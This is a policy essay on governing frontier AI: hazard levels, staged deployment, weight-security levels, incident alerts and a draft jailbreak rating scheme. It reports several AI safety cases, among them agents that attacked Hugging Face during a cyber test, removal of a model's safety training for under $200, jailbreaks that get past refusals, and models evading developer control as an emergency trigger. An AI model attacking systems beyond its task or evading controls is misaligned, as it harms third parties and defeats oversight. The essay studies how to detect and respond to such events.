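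Enforcement may even weaken frameworks. If a company is penalized for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, its lawyers will prefer the vague one. Developers already choose their words carefully. OpenAI wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review certain decisions, and Anthropic separates what it recommends for the industry from what it commits to doing itself.

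Supporters of the state laws can reply that publishing thresholds lets rivals, journalists and legislators criticise lax ones, and that regulators collect evidence that helps them write better rules later. That is a good reply if harm comes gradually and legislators act on what they learn. It is less reassuring when the first clear evidence of a danger might be a disaster.

The better reply is to judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it, which the EU and the FRONTIER Act both attempt. The AI Office can object that a developer's tiers don't keep the risk acceptable, and a licensed evaluator could report the imaginary company's threshold as a material weakness. Either would need a standard to judge by. The EU leaves "acceptable" largely undefined, and the American bill relies on a comparison of costs and benefits that careful people could calculate very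 differently. Minimum thresholds for a few of the worst dangers, with developers free to set stricter ones, would leave much less room for a weak framework. The common hazard scale that campaigners want the US government to write could supply those minimums while leaving the testing to companies.

### Paying the evaluator

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, developers would hire the evaluators that judge them. Both include rules to limit this conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance auditors and forbids auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other. For licensed evaluators, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who must also find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry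 before licensing it.

Under these rules, evaluators still have an incentive to please their clients. A developer that can't pay more for a favourable report can still hire a different evaluator next year. Very few companies are large enough to need a licensed evaluator, so losing one client could cost an evaluator much of its income.

Fathom argues that competition will improve the evaluators' methods, since the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate. Under the bill, an evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. This rule is sensible because it gives evaluators a reason to report problems. But evaluators would compete for developers' business, so the threat of losing a licence has to outweigh the temptation to be lenient.

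The threat will stay weak if it depends on waiting for disasters. If a lax evaluator's clients together run a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The evaluator would probably look as good as a strict one for that whole decade. It would also have little to fear from victims, since the bill protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

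The supporters' stronger reply is that the government doesn't have to wait. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an evaluator's findings. If officials did this regularly and at random, evaluators would have good reason to expect the checks to expose a lenient report. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

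Congress could go further and have the Under Secretary assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but they couldn't choose lenient evaluators. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover registration costs, so a levy would extend an arrangement the sponsors have accepted.

Even with clean funding, there may be too few qualified people. The Carnegie report suggests how small the field is. After finishing work on it, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California agency that receives incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't discredit its argument, but people with the right knowledge evidently move between developers, regulators and the organisations that advise on both.

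The FRONTIER Act depends on this small field for its most important check. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year of the first licence being granted to an organisation with capacity for the work. The Under Secretary would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the first evaluation might not begin until eighteen months or more after the bill became law. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect, and only the compliance audit would back up the developers' own thresholds.

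## How a level changes a deployment plan

A hazard level matters only if it changes what a developer does with a model. Most of the changes go into the deployment plan, which sets out who may use the model, when, and for what. A plan can include up to five steps:

1. The developer's own staff use the model.
2. Testers, some of them from outside the company, examine it.
3. Selected customers get access.
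4. The developer offers the model to everyone through its own servers.
5. The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them.

Staged access means taking these steps one at a time, with conditions for each. A developer can stop early or keep different users of the same model at different steps. For example, the public might get a version with strict filters while a vetted security firm gets a version with fewer filters.

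### What a higher level adds

Staff can misuse a model or lose control of it before customers have access. At a low level, staff may be free to use the model much like any other software. At a higher level, the developer may limit the model to named teams, record what they do with it, disconnect it from the internet, or stop work until better controls are ready.

Testers often need a model without its filters to find out what it can do, so testing can be riskier than an ordinary release to the same number of people. A higher level typically means fewer testers and more secure computers. It also means protecting the weights before the final tests begin, as the Oxford memo recommended.

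A developer that releases a model only to selected customers can check who they are and what they want it for, and can end their access if they misuse it. In a general release, the developer gives up most of this vetting and has to rely on filters and monitoring. At a higher level, it may have to write a safety case before the general release or withhold some of the model's functions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares developers' frameworks, some of which tie a level directly to a deployment step. In one, Level 1 requires basic safeguards and leaves open-source release possible, while Level 4 requires the strongest safety and security measures. In another, a developer that identifies a risk either limits the system to authorised users or withholds it until more safeguards are in place, depending on the use.

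### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model for download is the only step a developer can't reverse. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off an abuser, repair a filter or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company loses all these powers over any downloaded copy.

Tests before release are also less informative about a published model, because other people will change it. They can retrain it, remove its safeguards or build it into an agent with access to tools, and then upload the result for others to change again. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computation. Customers have also removed protections from a hosted model through the developer's retraining service, but there the developer can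 notice and intervene.

A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore test what the model can do after a determined attacker has removed its safeguards. It also has to allow for abilities that its tests missed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they missed a dangerous one. If the developer hosts the model and can fix the problem within a week of discovering it, the expected exposure after discovery is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 days. If the developer has published the weights, and attackers find them useful for three more years, it is 0.05 × 1,095 ≈ 55 days, more than 150 times as long. To get back to 0.35 days, the developer would have to cut the chance of a missed ability from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,000. (All these figures are assumptions, but the gap would remain large under most others.)

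Publishing a model's weights lets people run it privately, adapt it to neglected languages, study it without the developer's permission and avoid depending on a few companies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. For a weak model, these benefits probably outweigh the risk, since even a version without safeguards can't do much harm. Toh and Jain would keep open weights for such models and rule them out for frontier models.

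### RAND's five security levels

Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the thief chooses who gets the copies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades protection by the attackers it should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
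- **SL5:** operations that those agencies treat as a top priority.

Each level should also stop the attackers listed below it in strength.

A model can be safe to offer as a service and still be dangerous if stolen, because a thief can use it without the developer's filters. A thief who removed the safeguards from Claude Opus 5.5 could presumably do at least as well as a customer with Red Team Access, for whom the model completed most of Anthropic's cyber challenges. A developer therefore can't base its security level on how safely the public version behaves.

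This makes Google DeepMind's recommendation of SL2 for its cyber threshold look low. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates, which are among the groups most likely to want a model that helps with cyberattacks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes a similar complaint about an earlier Google plan to use SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He thinks companies invest too little in security because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily falls behind rivals that don't.

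SL5 is hard to reach because states can attack in so many ways. Nevo's list of possible attacks includes exploiting unknown software flaws, bribery, tampering with hardware before delivery, reading signals that leak from equipment, and armed break-ins. A leading AI company may have billions of lines of code, any of which could contain a weakness. Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, so the service itself needs limits.

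According to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan allows full use of a frontier model while defending it against a determined attack by a highly capable state. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, partly so that a developer has somewhere to put a model if it turns out to need the strongest protection after it has been trained.

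The government would own the large facilities and companies would help operate them, which would change who controls deployment. If a hazard level required SL5 and only the government owned an SL5 facility, officials could delay a model's deployment by not giving it space, no matter who had written the level. The Department of Energy has a similar advantage over its nuclear contractors because it owns the buildings.

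### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It halted any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. In effect, the company was already treating the model as Critical before it formally assigned that level on 1 September.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions, but OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

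OpenAI's highest grade therefore delayed some work and narrowed the release, but the public still got the model within four weeks of the first warning. That is defensible if the refusals are reliable. Most people who use Astra for writing or mathematics don't need its ability to attack networks, and withholding the whole model from them would have been a large loss. But a jailbreak that got past the refusals could give any customer the functions that OpenAI meant for a few testers.

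### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had instead restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

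Restricting the model gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The protection comes mainly from choosing customers carefully, so it doesn't require filters that can tell an attack from a legitimate test. The restriction also excludes nearly everyone, including people who would have used the model for something unrelated to security. Anthropic restricted the model even though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so a company can restrict a model severely even when its published levels don't require it to.

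Anthropic later offered its Fable 5 model to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous requests. The US government then forced Anthropic in June to suspend access to Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes long negotiations in which Anthropic had to explain what its classifiers could and couldn't do before officials accepted Fable's release. Leicht adds that this safeguard would never satisfy officials for an open-weight model, because users could train it away.

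By September, the public could use Claude Opus 5.5 with strict cyber safeguards, while customers in Anthropic's verification programme could have fewer requests blocked. Anthropic had moved from deciding who could use a model to deciding what each user could do with it, an approach closer to OpenAI's plan for Astra.

The government's intervention worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to suspend access would not have affected existing copies. Officials had not explained when they would intervene in this way. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to restrict a model's development, release, export or continued deployment, or access to it by customers or foreign nationals (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

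### One model under three regimes

Heron is a fictional model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its American developer has finished training it and wants to sell access to vetted security firms first and to the public 30 days later. The developer doesn't plan to publish the weights.

The table compares three regimes. Under the developer's own framework, which resembles OpenAI's, tests place Heron at High. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer takes part voluntarily and also prepares its usual safeguards. Under the common hazard scale, agencies have already published the levels, and the safeguards for Heron's level happen to match those the developer had planned. Days marked "assumed" are based on invented durations. The only duration from an official document is the order's 30-day limit on government access.

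| Day | Developer's framework | Executive Order 14409 | Common hazard scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start testing Heron | Staff start testing Heron | Staff start testing, with federal examiners already at the company |
| 14 (assumed) | Tests place Heron at High; engineers start building safeguards | Developer asks the NSA whether Heron is a covered model | Tests place Heron on a high level; engineers start building safeguards |
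| 24 (assumed) | Work continues | NSA designates Heron as covered; government access begins | Work continues |
| 35 (assumed) | Safeguards are ready; internal review begins | Safeguards are ready; internal review begins | Safeguards are ready; examiners begin checking them |
| 42 (assumed) | Leadership approves; security firms get access | Leadership approves; government access continues | Examiners continue checking |
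| 49 (assumed) | Security firms use Heron | Government access continues | Examiners are satisfied; security firms get access |
| 54 (assumed start + 30 days) | Security firms use Heron | Government access ends; trusted partners get Heron | Security firms use Heron |
| 72 (assumed) | General release | Partners use Heron | Security firms use Heron |
| 79 (assumed) | | Partners use Heron | General release |
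| 84 (assumed) | | General release | |

Compared with the developer's framework, the order delays Heron by 12 days in this example, and the hazard scale delays it by seven. The ranking depends on the invented durations, so where each regime can intervene matters more than the totals.

#### Under the developer's framework

The internal review could delay Heron's release. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires staff to compile a Safeguards Report. The report should list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence that the safeguards work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

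The group could recommend limiting Heron to security firms or holding it back, but leadership decides, so only the company can stop the release. The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a rival released a similar model with weak safeguards on day 30, the same report might support a wider release on day 42, even though Heron was no safer.

#### Under the executive order

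Government access can delay Heron, but good planning could remove the delay. If the developer asked on day 0, when testing had just started, and the NSA again took ten days, government access would end on day 40, before the developer finished its own review. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for the access period and to prepare for the classified tests, including by getting security clearances.

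Mondaq and Tom's Hardware report that an earlier draft of the order set the limit at 90 days. Under that limit, Heron's partners would have waited until day 114, and an early request could not have avoided most of that delay. The shorter limit makes participation much less burdensome for developers, but it also gives officials less time to find dangers.

The order can narrow the release through the choice of trusted partners, but can't stop the release. The developer could release Heron on day 42 without taking part. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for refusing, although the developer might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

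In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the order works in practice as involuntary preapproval. It cites the loss of public access to Fable and the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. These cases show that officials can restrict releases, but not that the order gives them that power. The government used a separate export-control order against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Heron's developer would have to plan for such an intervention at any time, including after general release.

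The company couldn't plan very precisely, because the administration had still not published its framework on 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The table's ten days for the NSA's decision are therefore a guess, and a real company might also have to guess.

#### Under the common hazard scale

Federal examiners would see Heron while the company was still building it, so they could object before day 0. This helps considerably because a developer can change its security more easily before training than when customers are waiting.

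The delay would depend largely on the safeguards required at Heron's level. Suppose the level requires SL3 and the examiners find on day 49 that insiders could copy the weights. If the company needs 60 days to fix this and the examiners need another 14 to check the fix, security firms get Heron on day 123 and the public gets it on day 153. If the level requires SL5, the company can't comply until someone builds a suitable facility.

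A level could also limit some functions to vetted users. But because *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does not settle who can stop a release, the developer might still release Heron on day 42 over the examiners' recorded objections.

### Access tiers for users

Staged access normally starts with the developer deciding how to release a model. Toh and Jain want public bodies to decide instead which classes of people may obtain systems of different abilities. Their proposal has three tiers:

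| Tier | Users | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open, and anonymous if users wish | Suitable for publication |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, increasing with capability | Open or restricted |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with approved purposes | Recorded and revocable | Not publicly downloadable |

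Regulators would look at a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of the four indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A modest model that runs a power grid could be in Tier 3 because of where people use it. A developer couldn't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by advertising it as a classroom assistant.

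Taking the maximum is cautious, but it makes regulators more likely to place a system in too high a tier. If each of the four assessments has an independent 10% chance of wrongly indicating Tier 3, a system that belongs lower has a 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% chance of being placed in Tier 3. Real errors would probably overlap, which would lower the figure. Regulators would still need an appeal process, because a single bad test could cause most users to lose access to a useful system.

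Tier 3 might also be too broad. The proposal measures autonomy on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 both push a system towards Tier 3, and level 3 covers systems that work for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. Many businesses already use such agents to write software and might have to qualify as vetted organisations to keep doing so.

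As a frontier model, Astra would belong in Tier 3, so ordinary ChatGPT users would apparently lose access to it, even though OpenAI gave them a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A better rule would assign a tier to each combination of user and function, roughly as Anthropic does for cybersecurity customers. A student could then use a frontier model for history essays without getting its help to hack a bank.

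Toh and Jain define the permitted breadth of access as the widest that keeps expected risk below the maximum a regulator sets. If a developer showed that its safeguards had improved, the regulator could allow more users without changing that maximum. The formula has the same practical weakness as other risk thresholds, and the paper's curves are illustrations.

Toh and Jain recommend that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define and govern the tiers. They imagine an international organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the protocols computers use to communicate. But companies follow internet protocols because their products won't connect otherwise. A developer that ignored an access tier would gain customers, so this scheme would need legal force.

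### Staged access and large incumbents

Critics object that staged access helps companies that are already large. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems and learn to use the model before its competitors do. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, warns that the executive order's trusted-partner arrangement could give certain companies preferential access to the most capable models. Without published criteria for partners, a smaller company can't tell how to qualify.

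Small developers are also at a disadvantage. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that smaller AI companies will have no way to know what the classified threshold is or how consistently officials apply it, whereas a large developer can have staff with security clearances and regular contact with the NSA. A security and compliance team costing $10 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a developer that earns $20 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

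Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would reduce this with a broad Tier 2 and access to Tier 3 for vetted researchers and auditors, but they concede that the problem would remain.

Early access can also help people who never get it. If a large company uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a common web browser and the browser's maker repairs it, a village shop that uses the browser gets the repair too, but it gets no such help with software that only it uses. Levi and colleagues note that the order does mention rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to publish criteria based on an organisation's function would make it easier for these operators to claim that access.

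Political connections, as well as size, may decide who benefits. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the designation. Even a large developer could lose from staged access if it has poor political connections, so the objection is partly about official discretion.

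Companies left waiting may also turn to models that no American developer can monitor or withdraw. The senators who wrote in August argued that unpredictable restrictions give businesses a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk.

Staged access can still be reasonable for a model like Heron, but these concerns are a reason to publish the criteria for early access and set a date for reviewing each restriction. Competitors can probably catch up with large companies that get a model 30 days early, but the head start could become permanent if early access has no end date.

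## Alert levels that rise and fall with events

A deployment plan depends on what a developer knows before release. Later, someone may discover a new jailbreak, steal the weights, or find that an agent has broken into another company's computers. Developers, defenders and officials then need an alert level that rises in response and falls once the danger has passed.

For that, an alert system needs:

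1. a trigger, which is a kind of event that people have agreed in advance to treat as serious;
2. someone in a position to see it;
3. a deadline for reporting it;
4. a response that each recipient should carry out;
5. a rule for standing down.

Alert levels need reporting deadlines and rules for standing down much more than a hazard scale does. A developer chooses when to test a model for its hazard rating, and the result can stand for months. Nobody chooses when an incident happens, and the first person to notice one often works for the company it will embarrass. Without a deadline, that company can delay reporting the incident until its lawyers have finished reviewing it. An alert can also become permanent if there is no rule for lowering it, as partly happened with America's colour-coded terrorism warnings.

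### The Homeland Security Advisory System

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five colours: green for a low risk of terrorism, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. Officials started at yellow and had changed the level 16 times by August 2006.

Five of those changes raised the whole country to orange, for 10 to 30 days each, or 93 days in total. Later alerts were narrower. One covered financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington for just over three months in 2004, and another covered mass transit for five weeks after the London bombings of July 2005. Officials used red once, for flights from Britain in August 2006, and lowered the level to orange three days later. Aviation then stayed at orange and everything else at yellow until the system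 ended in April 2011. Officials never used green or blue, so the five-level scale had two levels for most purposes.

A task force reviewed the system in 2009. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records its main finding, that the warnings had worked reasonably well for institutions but poorly for the public. Police forces, fire departments and companies had made detailed plans for each level. Ordinary people mostly learned that they should worry more, but not what to do.

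The review's executive summary, reproduced by Security Debrief, says a central fault was that the level went up more easily than it came down. The task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways" and proposed that any raised alert return to a normal "guarded" level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. William Webster, the task force's co-chair, told the council that the burden should fall on those who wanted to keep an alert in place.

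This fault probably arises because an official who lowers the level a week before an attack will be blamed, while one who leaves it up for another month will hardly be noticed.

The procedures were also weak. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) found that, more than two years after the system began, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not officially documented how it would communicate changes of level. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) listed vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change among the problems. In 2009 the task force was still asking for dedicated staff and criteria for issuing alerts. Because the government had published no criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether the current colour was right.

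The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that a colour scheme would need substantial reform and that three levels were enough. In January 2011 DHS announced that it would replace the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which would give more timely and detailed information. According to the White House's *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would summarise a threat and describe it as either elevated or imminent. Alerts also included advice on what to do and an end date. The Washington Times (2011) quoted the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, as saying the old system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics". In 2015 DHS added an intermediate level, apparently because two levels were too few.

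### Which faults would carry over to AI

The difficulty of lowering an alert would carry over almost unchanged. An AI official would face the same lopsided blame, and new incidents would keep arriving before people had forgotten the old ones. Suppose serious incidents occur at random at a rate of λ a day, and each sets off an alert that lasts T days. The share of the time with at least one alert in force is

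1 − e^(−λT).

At a hypothetical rate of 12 incidents a year, with alerts lasting 30 days, λT = 12 × 30/365 ≈ 0.99, and an alert is in force 63% of the time. The task force's 15-day limit would reduce that to 39%. If officials also divided the alerts evenly among four sectors, so that hospitals received only alerts that concerned them, each sector would be on alert about 12% of the time. An expiry date therefore works best when combined with narrow targeting.

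Vagueness would also be a problem for AI alerts, as it was for the old system. A member of the public can do very little when told that the AI threat is "high", but a hospital told which software to repair can act the same day, and a developer told about a new jailbreak can test its own models for it. AI alerts should therefore go mainly to institutions, the audience the old system worked for.

A permanent alert can also give officials power permanently. In November 2002 the city of Columbus, Georgia, made protesters pass through metal detectors, and it later cited the yellow alert to help justify the searches. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, noting that the country had been at yellow for more than two and a half years. The same danger would arise if a high AI alert let officials suspend models, which some US bills would allow in an emergency.

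Criteria for AI alerts should be easier to publish than criteria for terrorism alerts. Terrorism alerts usually depended on secret intelligence about what people might be planning, but many AI alerts would follow something that had already happened, such as a break-in or a theft. Governments could publish criteria for such events without exposing informants.

Some of these events have no natural end, though. An alert for a jailbreak can end once the developer has closed it and tested the fix, but a thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them. The old system's alert for financial firms is a useful precedent. Officials ended it in November 2004, after the firms and local authorities had put permanent protection in place. An alert for stolen weights could likewise end once defenders had made lasting changes that assumed the thief had the model.

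### When an incident should involve other countries

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose triggers for an international response. They reviewed California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, along with incident rules from fields such as health, nuclear power, finance and aviation. From 27 candidate considerations they chose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

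1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within the scheme's scope? Some governments may exclude military uses, for example.
3. Does it belong to a short list of emergencies that call for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was the harm?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Could it do irreversible harm beyond the country where it happened?
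8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The emergencies in the third step include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a highly dangerous model's weights, and a system that has evaded its developer's control. For these, the assessor doesn't wait for proof of harm. An incident can lead to an escalation that mobilises an international response, an alert that offers information or support, or no action. A near miss can justify an alert.

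Gomez and her co-authors tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of each. Five of the documented incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one that led to escalation, state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on several countries. In one that led to an alert, security researchers used an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes.

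The assessors discarded one of the three cases under the first criterion because AI might have helped detect the danger but had not caused it. In that case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Discarding it may be right for an international AI alert, but a national scheme should probably still require someone to notify the police.

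#### Where existing thresholds fall short

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues contrast this largely qualitative approach with the more quantitative one in SB 53, but find that both laws can miss incidents for similar reasons.

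The first is a requirement for confirmed harm. A developer that detects the theft of its weights still can't see what the thief does with them. If it must wait for evidence of injury or damage, it may report the theft too late to prevent either.

An alert system can also fail by judging every incident separately. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including images of minors. Thousands of people were acting without coordination, so assessing each image by itself would miss the scale of the harm. DORA, the EU's law on the resilience of banks' computer systems, is one precedent for assessing related incidents together. For AI, the assessor would group incidents within a set period that share a cause, such as the same model, a similar behaviour or a common attacker.

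Some thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. Under the EU Act, a company may have to decide whether an incident infringed obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, a question lawyers could debate for months. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand and to practise with real cases.

The last problem is harm that can't be traced to a single event. OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That number doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused their distress, and there is no clear point when an incident began. An alert would need an agreed baseline and a limit on how far the number may rise above it. Until regulators set these, each developer in effect chooses its own.

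Better triggers also need data from those who can detect an incident. Russia's military intelligence agency funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce false news. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the campaigns, which had produced no signal in any developer's systems. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore suggest mapping who can see what at each stage of an incident before deciding where to put the triggers.

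Ten incidents are too few to measure how often the criteria go wrong, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The severity scale also involves value judgements, since somebody has to decide how much psychological distress is as serious as a damaged power station. The case against waiting for confirmed harm follows from what a developer can and can't observe, so it doesn't depend on these ten incidents or on the severity scale.

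### Notice to government within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty that does not require confirmed harm. The regime has three phases and copies features of US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

In the first, a developer writes a national security case before it releases a frontier system to the public. This is a safety case limited to threats such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. It might claim that the system can't help someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a user with that background exploited a flaw with the system's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the target suffered no damage.

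The second phase starts when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency can then coordinate emergency containment to limit the harm.

In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the system. It can require all relevant developers to improve their security, including those that had no incident. This power may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a weakness in one company's model often exists in others.

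The definition of an incident is clever, but it gives the developer a good deal of control over what it must report. A company that makes few or vague claims in its national security case will have few incidents to report. SB 53 has the same weakness, and the remedy is again for someone outside the company to judge whether the case is good enough. A developer with a very detailed case could send the agency so many minor reports that officials overlook a serious one, so the proposal would work better if it graded incidents by urgency.

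The proposed regime also covers only systems the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally, but leaves these out. This was a reasonable way to keep the proposal simple in 2025, though events in 2026 made the omission look like a serious gap.

### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the industry's Frontier Model Forum published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which grades one kind of trigger, jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

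An assessor gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure its severity and two its likelihood:

| Score | Part of | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
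| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | An expert has to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the task runs automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework adds the severity and likelihood results and converts the total into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

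Such limits are necessary because simply adding the scores can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new but is broad, easy to use and easy to find would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that restores a model's full abilities, but only for a single task and when used by an expert, would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. Without a ceiling on the first score and a floor under the second, security teams might deal with the useless jailbreak first.

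A shared rating would help when the same jailbreak affects several companies, since each could tell the others how urgent it was without arguing about terms. But capability gain measures what a jailbreak adds to the models and tools attackers already have, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. That makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it would be a bad rule for lowering an alert, because a competitor's release of a dangerous model could lower the rating just as the public faced more danger.

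To turn a rating into an alert, governments or companies would also have to decide who is told about a critical jailbreak, how soon, and what the recipients must do. The forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Anthropic had proposed a very similar scheme in July, after the temporary loss of access to its Fable 5 model. Tom's Hardware suspects that this proposal influenced the forum's draft but could not confirm it.

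### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what a 24-hour rule could and couldn't have done. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind it, and moved to contain them. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published their accounts on 26 August.

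The victim therefore made the attack public four days before the developer recognised its own part in it. The timing of an alert would have depended on who must report the incident and how long they have to do so. The table assumes that the incident met each rule's definition and that New York's RAISE Act was already in force.

| Rule | Who reports | Clock starts | Notice due by |
|---|---|---|---|
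| 24 hours, extended to victims | Hugging Face | 16 July at the latest | 17 July |
| 24 hours from discovery | OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | OpenAI | 20 July | 23 July |
| SB 53, normally 15 days | OpenAI | 20 July | 4 August |

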